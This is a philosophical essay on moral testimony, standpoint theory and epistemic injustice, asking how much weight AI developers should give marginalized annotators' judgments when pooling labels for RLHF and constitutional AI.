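# Standpoint, Epistemic Injustice and the Weight of Minority Moral Testimony

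## Moral testimony and the question of weight

Moral testimony is a person's statement that an act, practice or policy is right, wrong, harmful or unjust, offered for others to believe. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far anyone should rely on it. A newer dispute is about whose testimony deserves the most reliance. Some philosophers argue that marginalized people are better placed than others to recognize certain wrongs, and some argue that discounting their testimony does them an injustice. Both arguments now have a practical use, because companies train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on the moral judgments of large numbers of people, and someone has to decide how much each judgment counts.

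Suppose an AI developer asks 100 people whether a certain kind of joke about disabled people is harmful. Sixty-two say no and 38 say yes. Ten of the 100 are disabled, and all ten say yes. If each answer counts as one vote, the joke is judged harmless. To reverse that result, each disabled respondent's answer would have to count for more than 3.4 votes. What should the developer conclude?

Disagreement of this kind does occur, though less tidily. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024), a Cornell University study, collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist (demeaning to disabled people) and 25 not. It asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate up to ten comments each for toxicity on a ten-point scale. The disabled raters gave the ableist comments 7.07 on average, and the non-disabled raters gave them 6.01. The two groups hardly differed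 on the other 25 comments (2.55 and 2.44), so the disabled raters were not simply harsher about everything. The gap on the ableist comments is modest compared with the standard deviation of the ratings, which was about two points in each group. The researchers also found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people complained of ableism, which probably made disagreement in this direction more likely. The difference in averages also does not show which group was right.

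### How human judgments enter AI systems

The simplest route is labeling. Annotators, people whom a developer pays or asks to label or compare texts, mark each text as harmful or harmless, and the developer trains a program to predict the marks. When annotators disagree, according to *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), developers typically take the majority answer, average the answers, or have an expert pick one. The program receives only the single result, with no record of who held which view or why.

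Chatbots learn mostly from comparisons, and the standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, annotators rank several answers that a language model has given to the same prompt. Second, the developer pools the rankings where more than one person has judged the same answers. Third, the developer uses the pooled rankings to build a reward model, a program that can score any answer, including those no annotator has seen. Fourth, the developer trains the language model further so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

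Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out the mathematics in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The usual method gives every answer a score and assumes that the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose a user asks for the joke, A tells it, B declines, and the 100 judges prefer A by 62 to 38. The scores that fit this split differ by ln(62/38), or about 0.49. The last step of training multiplies the model's odds of giving A rather than B by e^(βd), where the developer chooses β to set how strongly training favors high scores. In the idealized case, with β at 10, a model that was equally likely to give either answer becomes about 134 times as likely to tell the joke as to decline. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems lose the split even earlier, because the developer takes the majority vote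 on each comparison and treats the minority votes as noise.

Developers also write rules. In constitutional AI, people choose a set of principles, called a constitution, and a language model, instead of annotators, judges which answers comply with them. A principle against mocking disabled people would rule out the joke without a vote on it. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself the product of pooling people's views. In collective constitutional AI, a variant that Coyne describes, an outside body chooses the principles, selected for instance because it is representative of the public, and the ten disabled judges could be outvoted on the principles too.

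The selection of annotators can give some views more weight before anyone votes. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF system from 2022, to their own preferences. Their screening counted against prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such screening could exclude a disabled applicant who saw harm where the researchers saw none.

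### Trusting a verdict without its reasons

A label that reads "harmful", with nothing attached, is a stark instance of what Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls "pure moral testimony", a moral claim that comes without supporting reasons. Philosophers find reliance on such claims puzzling. Hills imagines someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody minds if this person takes a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd to accept on the friend's word alone that eating them is wrong. To form a moral belief purely on such testimony is to defer, which means accepting another person's judgment as settling the question without checking the reasons for it.

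Hills has an explanation for why this seems odd even if the friend is right and one could gain knowledge by trusting her. Testimony, Hills argues, can pass on the knowledge that something is wrong but usually not an understanding of why. Understanding is a set of abilities, such as explaining the reason in one's own words and recognizing it in a similar case, and people acquire it by practice. A virtuous person would normally use it to reach her own judgment. People who lack it may still do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

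Hills takes an example of such a person, Peter, from Karen Jones (1999). Peter is committed to opposing sexism but recognizes only blatant cases. When women he knows call certain men sexist, he cannot see their reasons, or cannot see them as reasons. Karen Jones thinks he should have been willing to take the women's word for it. In *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, Erich Matthew Jones (2025) argues that if testimony can justify beliefs about other matters, it is no more problematic for it to justify moral beliefs.

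A developer with no experience of disability may be in much the same position as Peter. Hills's concern for the character of the person who defers has little force here, since the developer is collecting labels to get accurate ones, not to become virtuous. Her point about new cases is harder to set aside, because a system trained on verdicts without reasons will still have to deal with jokes that no annotator judged.

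*Why You Ought to Defer*, by Pearlman and Williams, avoids the puzzle by limiting its defence of deference to cases where the speaker has relevant non-moral information that the hearer lacks. A disabled judge may know, for instance, how people behave toward her after such jokes have been told in an office. Relying on her then looks less like giving up one's own moral judgment and more like relying on the friend who knows that animals can suffer.

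### Evidence or preference

All of this assumes that the 100 answers are evidence, and hence that the judges can be right or wrong about the joke. In that case, 62 people can be mistaken and a few well-placed witnesses can outweigh them. A developer could instead regard the same answers as preferences, and aim to build a system that serves them as well as possible. Then nobody has made a mistake, and the developer has to decide whom to satisfy and how much each person's satisfaction matters.

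Coyne draws finer distinctions among the roles annotators can play. They may extend the developer's judgments to cases the developer has no time to consider, in which case the developer is free to overrule them. They may supply evidence. Or they may have the authority to settle a dispute whether or not they settle it correctly, as a randomly chosen and representative body arguably does. Evidence can concern either the facts or the community's opinion of them, and this affects how much weight the ten disabled judges should get. If the developer wants to know what the public thinks of the joke, and the 100 are a fair sample, the estimate is that 62% think it harmless, and giving the ten extra weight would only make that estimate worse. If the developer wants to know whether the joke does harm, a wide range of annotators is needed because, on Coyne's account, outsiders often cannot anticipate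 how a decision will hurt the people it affects. A pool in proportion to the population may not supply that range.

So a single word in the question matters a good deal. Coyne treats whether something is offensive as purely a matter of community standards, whereas whether it is "harmful" can be a question of independent fact. Annotators seldom learn which is meant. InstructGPT's annotators were instructed to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne doubts that anyone reading this could tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view. The developer in the joke example may likewise be unable to tell what the 62 meant. Some may have meant that the joke does no damage, and others that most people would not mind it.

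### Outvoted, few or marginalized

"Minority" can mean being on the losing side of a count, being few, or belonging to a marginalized group, which is a social group of any size subject to systematic disadvantage in power, treatment or opportunity. Pearlman and Williams locate this disadvantage in dealings between individuals, in institutions such as schools, courts and hospitals, and in wider social structures that no particular person or policy brings about. In the joke example, the ten disabled judges are a minority in all three senses. The 28 non-disabled judges who voted the same way are not, and although they also lost the vote, they have no obvious special claim to be heard on this subject.

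A group can also lack power without being a numerical minority. Women make up about half of humanity, yet nearly every state kept them from voting in national elections until the twentieth century. Black South Africans under apartheid greatly outnumbered the white population that ruled them, but the state excluded them from its elections. The United Nations' *Minority Rights* (2010), a guide for the organization's staff, cites them as a numerical majority in a "non-dominant position". According to the guide, no internationally agreed definition of a minority exists. In 1977, the UN rapporteur Francesco Capotorti proposed a well-known definition that required a group to be non-dominant, smaller than the rest of the population, and different from it in ethnicity, religion or language. Disabled people are fewer than the rest of the population and often powerless, but they do not meet the last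 condition.

Slaveholders are the opposite case. In 1833 the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire, despite long resistance from a small, wealthy group of owners. They lost, but they had enough influence to secure £20 million in compensation, while the people they had enslaved received nothing.

An argument from marginalization therefore does not support all outvoted views, such as the slaveholders'. Where a marginalized group is in the majority, the argument adds weight to the side that is already winning. It also applies only to some subjects. Pearlman and Williams claim that marginalized people have more of the relevant information about their own experience as members of the group. That information would help a disabled judge with the joke, but presumably not with a dispute about fishing quotas.

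### Reasons for extra weight

Giving a judgment extra weight means counting it as more than one equal vote while still treating it as one piece of evidence among others. Someone might argue for giving the ten disabled judges extra weight because they know more about jokes of this kind, because ignoring them would be unjust, or because they have more at stake. People often give these reasons together, but each can hold without the others. A doctor may be an expert on a treatment she will never need, while a newborn patient has a great deal at stake in it and knows nothing about it. Dismissing a speaker out of prejudice is unjust even when she happens to be wrong.

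The reasons also call for different amounts of weight. If the ten know more, their extra weight should depend on how much more accurate they are, if at all. If their votes have been unjustly discounted, removing the discount may only restore ten votes to the weight of ten. Having more at stake gives people a claim to influence over the decision, but it is not evidence that the joke is harmful. Stakes alone are also an awkward reason for giving people more weight, because slaveholders had a lot at stake in abolition, even if the people they enslaved had far more.

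The claim that marginalized people know more is developed most fully in standpoint theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the theory to Hegel's account of master and slave, and then to Karl Marx and the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, who held that workers were better placed than owners to understand capitalism. Feminist theorists extended this idea to women and then to other subordinate groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Social Epistemology* credits the main statements of the theory to Nancy Hartsock (1983), Sandra Harding (1986, 1991) and Patricia Hill Collins (1990). They use "standpoint" to mean a critical understanding of how power shapes a group's situation, which people reach through collective reflection and struggle. People don't have a standpoint just because they belong to the group, so knowing that ten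 judges are disabled is not enough to show that they have one.

The charge of injustice comes from the British philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of the same name describes the book's subject as wrongs done to people "specifically in their capacity as a knower". Testimonial injustice occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when shared concepts cannot adequately express a group's experience because that group was excluded from shaping them. For example, before doctors recognized post-partum depression, husbands, friends and doctors were suspicious of women who had it. Arzberger and colleagues bring the charge against AI training, arguing that pooling annotators' answers excludes or distorts marginalized perspectives.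 However, Fricker's central case involves a prejudiced hearer, whereas a majority vote gives every annotator in the pool the same weight.

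## Why marginalized people may know more about some wrongs

An architect who has never used a wheelchair is hired to make a city block accessible to people with physical disabilities. Despite her formal expertise, someone who uses a wheelchair every day may be better at predicting where her design will fail. *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole 2023) opens with a similar case, then defends standpoint theory as a set of three claims.

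The situated knowledge thesis is that people's social identity and material circumstances affect what they experience, and so what they are in a position to know. The epistemic privilege thesis is that social disadvantage can bring advantages in knowledge. The achievement thesis is that a standpoint takes work to achieve.

Toole argues that standpoint theorists have used the privilege thesis to make two claims. The first is that living in a marginalized social location gives people an epistemic advantage, meaning a better chance of getting certain questions right. The second is that a marginalized standpoint, once people have achieved it, yields more accurate knowledge than a dominant one. Toole calls the benefit of a social location an "advantage" and reserves "privilege" for the benefit of a standpoint.

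On Toole's definition, a person has an advantage on a question if they have more of the relevant evidence or handle it more competently. She borrows an example from the philosophy of disagreement. Two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If both have seen the bill and are equally good at arithmetic, neither has a reason to trust her own answer more. If one has had too much wine, or guessed without looking at the bill, the other is more likely to be right. The definition is a little too broad, because someone can have more evidence but handle it less competently, as when the friend who studied the bill more closely has also drunk too much.

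Achieving a standpoint is something like training. In consciousness-raising, people with similar experiences meet to compare them, look for patterns, and work out what in their social situation explains those patterns. Toole compares this with medical school. A patient who reads in his file that he has anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face may think he has been having panic attacks, while a doctor who reads the same file infers that he has high blood pressure. Catharine Saint-Croix also makes a comparison with experts in *Privilege and Position* (2020), an article on formal tools for standpoint theory. Saint-Croix observes that mechanics and oncologists have more evidence than other people and reason better with it, but that merely having a job as an oncologist does not make someone an expert.

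Toole gives the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists who worked together from about 1974 to 1980, as an example of a group with a standpoint. Their 1977 statement described what the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black nationalist movement had missed.

On this account, belonging to a marginalized group is neither necessary nor sufficient for having its standpoint. A man who has gone through consciousness-raising can have a feminist standpoint, and a woman who hasn't gone through it does not have one. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, attributes to Sharon Crasnow and Patricia Hill Collins the stricter view that only members of a group can achieve its standpoint. Tilton rejects this view, partly because it gives members of dominant groups an excuse for staying ignorant. On either view, a developer would need some way to tell which judges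 have achieved a standpoint, and Toole leaves open how to do this.

### Sources of the advantage

The most obvious reason marginalized people may know more about some wrongs is that they have more evidence. Tilton suggests that a woman in a philosophy department will probably give a more accurate answer than a man there about whether the department is sexist. Her colleagues may treat her in ways that the men never see. A similar difference in evidence may explain a 2016 Pew poll in which 88% of Black Americans, but only 50% of white Americans, said that the police treat Black people less fairly. Kinney and Bright cite the poll in *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance*, alongside several studies of the justice system, including one which found that police officers take a harsher tone with Black drivers.

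People also work harder to understand what can hurt them. James Baldwin wrote that he had spent most of his life "watching white people and outwitting them, so that I might survive". *Those Who Know Better* (Wu 2023) takes the line from the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that Black people had to become amateur anthropologists of white society. White people had no comparable need to study Black people.

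Over time, this watchfulness can become habit. The philosopher Quill Kukla uses the term "second natures" for tendencies to notice certain things, which people acquire through training or long experience. A woman whose colleagues often interrupt her may start to notice whom else they interrupt. Such a habit could also produce false alarms, so someone who sees more sexism than others may not be seeing it more accurately. The disabled raters in the Cornell study, at least, showed little sign of raising false alarms.

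Concepts help people notice things too. Toole's example is "colorism", prejudice in favor of lighter skin. Someone who has the concept is more likely to notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than dark-skinned ones. Lacking a concept can harm people. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello, 2025) retells the story of Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University whom an eminent scientist repeatedly groped and once cornered in an elevator. She developed back and neck pains, asked for a transfer, did not get one, and quit. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not find words for what had happened, so she told the investigator that her reasons were personal, and her claim failed. Women with similar experiences later worked together to develop the concept of sexual harassment. Men can now learn this concept too,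 so this kind of advantage tends to shrink as the people who have it succeed in explaining their experiences.

Finally, marginalized people often know one another and can learn from each other's experiences. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), crediting the philosopher Lidal Dror, lists access to networks of other well-informed oppressed people among the reasons to expect them to know more. A disabled man who has never heard a cruel joke at work may have friends who have. But if ten people all rely on the same few friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent judgments would be.

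### When one group does not listen

Wu explains the advantage without relying on any of these sources, starting from the less controversial claim that dominant groups often ignore what marginalized people tell them. In one study that Wu cites, a woman on a law faculty had counted more than ten occasions when nobody responded to a point she made until a man repeated it. Wu uses computer simulations to test whether people could end up knowing more simply because others ignore them.

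The simulated people choose between two options, A and B. These could be two drugs, or two explanations of why a company hired someone from a particular social group. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds more often, say 60% of the time, but at first people know only that its success rate is either 60% or 40%. Each person starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In each round, those who are more than 50% confident in B try it, and the rest try A. Everyone then revises their confidence by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the people they listen to. Someone who is 70% confident in B and sees it succeed once moves to (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 78%. Trying A teaches people nothing new, because they already know its success rate, so if everyone gives up on B, they never find out that it is better.

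Wu then divides the people into two groups. Marginalized people learn from everyone's results, while dominant people ignore the results of the marginalized. Across 10,000 runs at each setting, with 3 to 18 people, the marginalized group discovered more often and sooner than the dominant group that B was better.

This is partly built into the model, because the marginalized people see everything the dominant people see and more. More surprisingly, they also did better than people in a community where everyone listened to everyone, even though they had no more information per round. If B fails a few times at the start by chance, a community that shares all its results quickly abandons it. Dominant people who miss some of those failures keep trying B for longer, and the marginalized group learns from the results. (The effect is unreliable when the problem is so easy that people solve it within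 about three rounds.) The dominant group and the community as a whole learn the truth less often than they would if the dominant group listened.

Small changes to the model make a large difference. If the dominant group discounts the marginalized group's testimony instead of ignoring it, the two groups always end up with the same belief, though the marginalized group gets there sooner. If the dominant group hides its results, the marginalized group may learn less than the dominant one. This limits what the model can explain, since oppressed people are often excluded from education and information.

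In Wu's model, the advantage also does not depend on experience of oppression or on the subject. Wu points out that industrial scientists who read academic research but keep their own results secret benefit in the same way. The claim that marginalized people know more can extend, in Saint-Croix's words, to "the social and natural world more broadly", and Wu's model is consistent with that. A developer who gives disabled judges extra weight on jokes about disability, but none on fishing quotas, needs a reason from outside the model. Wu offers the model as one possible explanation. In Wu and Zollman's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kevin Zollman, whose earlier model Wu adapted, discusses how hard it is to tell whether a network model applies to a particular social system.

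### Why the privileged might avoid finding out

Dominant people could often learn about their privileges for free, and it seems irrational not to. Kinney and Bright argue that not learning can be rational, and illustrate the puzzle with John, a white man about to take a train. He can buy a ticket for $50, or borrow his roommate's pass and pay a $250 fine if the conductor examines it closely. John thinks there is a 20% chance that conductors go easier on white passengers. If they do, the risk of a close look is 10%, and if they don't, it is 50%. The overall risk is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 42%. Using the pass would cost him $105 on average, so he buys the ticket.

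Suppose he could first find out whether the conductors are biased. He would use the pass if they were, at an average cost of $25, and buy the ticket if they weren't. His expected cost would fall to 0.2 × $25 + 0.8 × $50, or $45, so the information is worth $5 to him. According to standard decision theory, someone in John's position should never turn down such information if it is free.

But standard theory doesn't allow for a certain kind of caution. The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative lets people give more weight to the worst outcomes. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might square the probabilities. If John finds out about the conductors and acts on what he learns, he has a 98% chance of losing no more than $50 and an 18% chance of losing nothing.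 The value of finding out is then −250 + 0.98² × 200 + 0.18² × 50, or about −56.3, which is worse than the −50 of buying a ticket. John has reason to stay ignorant, because what he learns might lead him to take a gamble that looks too risky to him now.

Yong, in *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, gets the same figures from a case where John has to decide whether to step in when one passenger is shouting racial slurs at another. Yong then shows that small changes to the assumptions remove the result. If John thinks there is only an even chance that he will ever face the decision, finding out is slightly better than not (−36.6 against −37.5). If he is only mildly cautious, and raises the probabilities to the power of 1.1 instead of squaring them, the value of finding out is −46.8, and he should again want to know. So rational caution may explain some of privileged people's ignorance,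 but probably not most of it.

### Essentialism and the virtue of the oppressed

In 1997 Susan Hekman accused Nancy Hartsock, one of the founders of feminist standpoint theory, of essentialism, or treating all women as if they shared one nature. Hartsock vehemently denied it. She had traced women's better understanding to their experience of caring work and the female body, among other things, but Wu notes that it is unclear whether all women have these experiences. Women also differ in race, class and much else. Critics ask whether, if oppression brings knowledge, everyone must look for the most oppressed person in the world and learn from her.

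The achievement thesis is part of the answer, because a standpoint people have to work for cannot be a fixed trait of a group. Most standpoint theorists also describe the advantage of a social location as a tendency with exceptions. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, expect marginalized people to disagree with one another, for instance about whether a remark is a microaggression (a small everyday slight that expresses prejudice). They add that a Black woman's experience of oppression is not simply a white woman's plus a Black man's.

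These replies show that the theory is not essentialist, but they also make it harder to use for weighting votes. If the advantage is only a tendency, a particular judge labeled "disabled" may lack the experience that the label is meant to indicate. A deaf judge, for example, might know no more than anyone else about jokes aimed at wheelchair users. A generalization about averages is not essentialist, but someone has to check that it holds for the kind of joke in question.

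In his 1937 essay *The Superior Virtue of the Oppressed*, Bertrand Russell instead mocked people who credit the poor, women and subject nations with better characters than those who rule them. He pointed out that if subjection really improved people, it would be a kindness to keep them subject.

Standpoint theorists mostly don't claim what Russell mocked. Tilton reports that they widely reject what she calls the automatic privilege thesis, that marginalized people know better just because of their position. One problem with the thesis is that it cannot explain why some marginalized people sincerely believe in the ideologies that oppress them. The sources of advantage described above also don't require anyone to be good. A hostage, for example, may learn to read a kidnapper's moods out of fear. But Walter and Mossner list humility, curiosity and open-mindedness among the qualities that José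 Medina and others think oppression can foster, and Russell's mockery does apply to that claim unless someone shows it is true. He suggests that oppression would then be a kindness, but people can learn from experiences that nobody should have to go through. Wu warns against concluding that communities should ignore some of their members, which would be unjust and would usually leave the community knowing less.

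### From facts to moral verdicts

Marginalized people might know more about what is right and wrong even if they are no more virtuous than others. To judge the joke, a person needs to know some non-moral facts, such as what happens to disabled people in an office where such jokes are common. She also has to notice that the joke raises a moral question, and then answer it correctly.

The case that marginalized people have an advantage is strongest for facts about how others treat them and what happens as a result. Direct evidence, motives to understand and informed friends all help them learn these facts. The case is also fairly strong for noticing possible wrongs, where habits of attention and better concepts matter most. The philosopher Alison Jaggar describes "outlaw emotions", feelings that clash with what people think they ought to feel. For example, a woman may feel uneasy about a sexist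 compliment though she believes she should be flattered. Her unease gives her a reason to ask what is wrong with the compliment, even if she may not be able to say.

The formal models do not help much with moral verdicts. John lacks a fact about train conductors. Wu's simulated people find the truth because they can see whether option B succeeds or fails, but someone who misjudges a joke gets no comparable feedback. Two people could agree on every fact, including how much the joke hurts, and still disagree about whether the hurt outweighs the freedom to tell it.

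Walter and Mossner mention a broader view, which they attribute to Dular (2024), that the advantage may extend to the moral domain in general. This view would have to allow that powerful people can also have good moral judgment. William Wilberforce, for example, was a wealthy member of Parliament, yet according to *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, the philosophers Nathan King and Sarah McGrath agree that he and other opponents of slavery could reasonably believe they had an epistemic advantage over its defenders.

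Still, many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. If most of the 62 judges who called the joke harmless did so because they assumed that disabled people don't mind it, better information would change their verdicts. In that case, the ten disabled judges are more likely to be right about the moral question because they are more likely to be right about the facts.

### What being wronged teaches

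Dror thinks that oppressed people tend to know more about oppression, but almost entirely because they tend to have better evidence and stronger motives, both of which others could acquire. Dror imagines Jane, a white expert on the Black civil rights movement who knows every fact about racism in the United States that anyone could learn without being Black. Jane does not know what it feels like to be Black in a racist society. But Dror denies that this puts her at a disadvantage in understanding how racism works, since oppression is wrong mostly because of how people are treated, which Jane knows.

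Dror makes an exception for claims that are true because of how someone feels. If a remark is wrong because it hurts, the person it hurts is the first to know. Once she tells others, they can use her feelings as evidence too. Dror also has a moral reason to resist a larger exception. If people's position made it impossible for them to know better, they could not be blamed for their ignorance.

Vanello argues that Dror overlooks the pain of a person who has suffered a serious wrong and must make sense of her life as the life of someone to whom this happened. Vanello holds that this pain is part of what makes the act wrong. Carmita Wood had to rebuild her idea of herself to include having been harassed by a colleague, and when she understood what that was like, she understood something about harassment as well as herself. Vanello thinks this is why nobody would replace a Holocaust survivor's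 testimony with a historian's lecture, however much more the historian knew about the causes. The best witnesses can reflect on painful memories and draw from them an account that applies to other cases, but not every survivor can do this.

Vanello does not claim that victims are better judges overall. He accepts that a bystander who sees a man rubbing himself against a woman on a bus can tell at once that it is wrong. But the bystander may miss how bad it is, or one of the reasons why. This could affect a verdict on the joke, because people who underestimate a harm are more likely to think that something else outweighs it. But Vanello mainly sees those who have reflected on being wronged as teachers, who can give others new reasons and train them to notice similar wrongs, which a disabled judge cannot do just by ticking "harmful" on a form.

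Walter and Mossner go further and argue that outsiders cannot, even in principle, have some knowledge of oppression. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Peter Goldie, a man knows from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous. Then he slips, hears the ice crack, and thinks of the same danger with fear. According to Goldie, the man now understands the danger in a new way, and has not just added a feeling to his old thought.

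Walter and Mossner apply this to sexual harassment. The same touch or remark can be flirtation or harassment, depending partly on how the other person experiences it. Someone who has never experienced harassment can learn from others that groping, catcalling and standing too close usually count. But no list of examples covers every case. A man might look at a woman's chest for a moment too long, or a senior woman might tell a junior colleague at a team lunch that with lips like hers she could get away with anything. Walter and Mossner think that people with the right experience grasp such situations as a whole, while others have to piece them together and will sometimes fail.

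This shows that a checklist is a poor guide to new cases, but outsiders can learn in other ways. Doctors see many patients, find out who was ill, and so become good at recognizing diseases they have never had. A man who listened to enough women describe enough incidents might get better at recognizing harassment in the same way, though few men do. A strong reaction also doesn't always reveal a wrong. Walter and Mossner themselves mention white supremacists who feel excluded and ridiculed because they refuse to accept racial integration, but who are not oppressed. And if harassment depends on how its target experiences it, she has special authority about her own case, while other women who judge it from a description are predicting her reaction. They probably predict it better than men would, but they can be wrong.

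Walter and Mossner concede that the dispute makes little practical difference. Dror accepts that catching up with the oppressed may take so much time and work that privileged people have a reasonable excuse for knowing less. A developer deciding how to weight votes has to deal with the annotators as they are. Few of them will resemble Jane, so any advantage marginalized annotators have remains, even if others could acquire it.

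### If there are no objective moral facts

Some philosophers deny that any moral truths hold regardless of what people think. If they are right, nobody can know better than anyone else that the joke is objectively wrong. Much of the argument would still hold, because some people are better placed than others to know ordinary facts, such as how often people tell such jokes, whom the jokes hurt, and whether employers treat disabled staff worse afterwards. The models of Wu and of Kinney and Bright would also still apply, since they are about facts of this kind.

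People can also fail to notice what matters by their own values. Suppose the 62 judges care about not humiliating their colleagues and don't realize that the joke humiliates some of them. The ten disabled judges can correct them without appealing to any moral truth the 62 don't already accept. Part of Vanello's argument still holds. Wood's pain was real whatever the status of morality, but calling it part of the wrongness of what happened to her assumes that there is such a thing as wrongness, if only relative to human concerns.

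The claim that marginalized people judge better fails when everyone has the same information and the disagreement comes down to basic values. Without objective moral facts, neither side in such a dispute is more accurate. If moral truth depends instead on a community's standards, one side can be more accurate, but the standards may be the majority's. Marginalized people could then apply those standards better to a new case, but they could not show that the standards themselves were mistaken.

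Another worry is that standpoint theory leads to relativism about knowledge. Ashton's *Relativising Epistemic Advantage* argues that the theory is "clearly and unavoidably relativist" because it involves non-neutrality, which means, roughly, that there is no neutral position from which to rank one standpoint above another. If that is right, a majority might have no reason, by its own standards, to accept that an outvoted group's standpoint is better. The more modest claims about social location do not face this problem, since the architect and the wheelchair user can settle who was right about the city block by building it and seeing where people get stuck.

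## Defer, give extra weight, or include

A café owner marks an all-gender restroom with a sign showing a whimsical creature, such as a mermaid or an alien. A non-binary customer tells the owner that the sign is harmful, however kindly meant, and should come down, but doesn't say why. Suppose the customer is more likely than the owner to be right about such things. The owner could simply believe the customer, treat the customer's opinion as strong evidence, or ask for an explanation and think it over.

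### Taking someone's word for it

Pearlman and Williams, who use this case, think the owner ought to defer. They call this a prima facie duty, meaning a real duty that other considerations can override. It depends on three conditions: the owner has good reason to think the customer knows more about the matter, has no good reason to think the claim is false, and ought to trust the customer about it. The customer needn't be a full expert. In their example, a flight attendant calls for a doctor during a medical emergency and gets a veterinarian. The attendant should follow the vet's instructions because the vet knows more about medicine.

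On their account, the customer's statement works like a promise that the sign is harmful, as well as being evidence of it. Someone who accepts a promise doesn't then check it, so an owner who defers regards the question as settled, though new information can reopen it. Pearlman and Williams add that refusing to defer can be disrespectful, either to the customer's expertise or to the customer as a person who can make moral claims on others. They base the duty to defer on the customer's greater knowledge and the demands of respect together, allowing that either might not be enough by itself.

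Pearlman and Williams also distinguish believing testimony, which they call epistemic deference, from acting on it, which they call actional deference. For example, someone playing a video game has two seconds left to disarm a bomb, and teammates who have often misread the manual say to press the red button. The player presses it without believing them. Acting on testimony can also be a matter of degree. If a friend who once lied about a related matter says that a teacher molested her, they think it may be reasonable to withhold belief, but still right to comfort her and to warn her before a film that contains sexual violence. Similarly, a café owner who isn't convinced should take the sign down, since the owner would lose only a little amusement. The argument is weaker when acting on the testimony would require someone to give up a lot.

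In Karen Jones's example, Peter, who recognizes only blatant sexism, lived in a cooperative house that admitted new members only by unanimous vote. Other members rejected several men as sexist, but Peter felt he had to be able to endorse the group's decisions himself, so he moved out. Wiland (1999), in a review of Jones's article, doubts that Peter needed moral testimony, since he could have relied on his housemates only for the fact that a man treated women differently from men, and then applied his own principle that such treatment is usually unjust.

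Wiland thinks it is more natural to speak of trusting moral advice. He imagines that Peter lives in a house that decides by majority vote. A housemate Peter trusts tells him that a candidate seemed a bit sexist and that it would be wisest to pass him over, so Peter votes no. Her judgment affects two votes, although each member still has only one.

Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, describes a case of deference from his time teaching philosophy in an English prison. A man he calls Nick said it was a real injustice that the prison had not offered him a boiled egg in several years. Chamberlain believed him, though he could not fully explain the injustice and suspected that the kitchen had sensible reasons. He thinks people outside prison underestimate a small deprivation like this because they can hardly imagine how it feels on top of everything else prison imposes.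 Nick's testimony is good evidence of how the deprivation felt. Whether it was unjust also depends on things Nick may not have known, such as whether the kitchen could safely boil eggs for so many people.

Chamberlain agrees with Pearlman and Williams that good reasons can override the duty to defer. If Peter's housemates repeatedly accused only non-white men of sexism, Peter should remember the racist stereotype of such men as sexual predators and perhaps suspend belief while he looks into the accusations.

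David Borman's *First-Personal Moral Testimony* (2020) argues for deference to statements such as "that's demeaning to me". In Chamberlain's summary, Borman argues that everyone is the best judge of their own interests, so everyone has to rely on other people's testimony about theirs. On this view, Native Americans are best placed to say whether the team name "Washington Redskins" is offensive, and elderly people to say whether it is much worse for a young person to die than an old one. The argument does not depend on marginalization, and Borman denies that marginalized people have any special privilege beyond being the best judges of their own interests.

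Chamberlain replies that the people in Borman's examples all belong to groups that face discrimination. He also considers a case in which men complain that women are unjustly taking their jobs and the women disagree. Each group knows how the change affects its own members, but Chamberlain would trust the women because they are better placed to see how the change relates to the other injustices they face.

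Borman's view also leaves open who should weigh competing interests. People who enjoy jokes about disability are the best judges of how much they would mind giving them up, just as disabled people are the best judges of how much the jokes hurt. But being an authority on one's own interests doesn't qualify anyone to weigh them against someone else's. It may even be a disadvantage, since people have a motive to exaggerate what they stand to lose.

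Members of a marginalized group may also disagree. Pearlman and Williams think that if one member contradicts the group's consensus, the hearer should at least suspend belief, and may accept the consensus instead. If equally trustworthy members disagree and there is no consensus, the hearer has no duty to defer to any of them and must investigate further or use their own judgment. Pearlman and Williams rule out picking the one member who shares the hearer's opinion.

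### What deference leaves out

Hills's point that testimony rarely passes on understanding also applies to the café owner, who may take down the mermaid without knowing whether a unicorn would be any better. Hills also thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but on Hills's view he deserves no moral credit.

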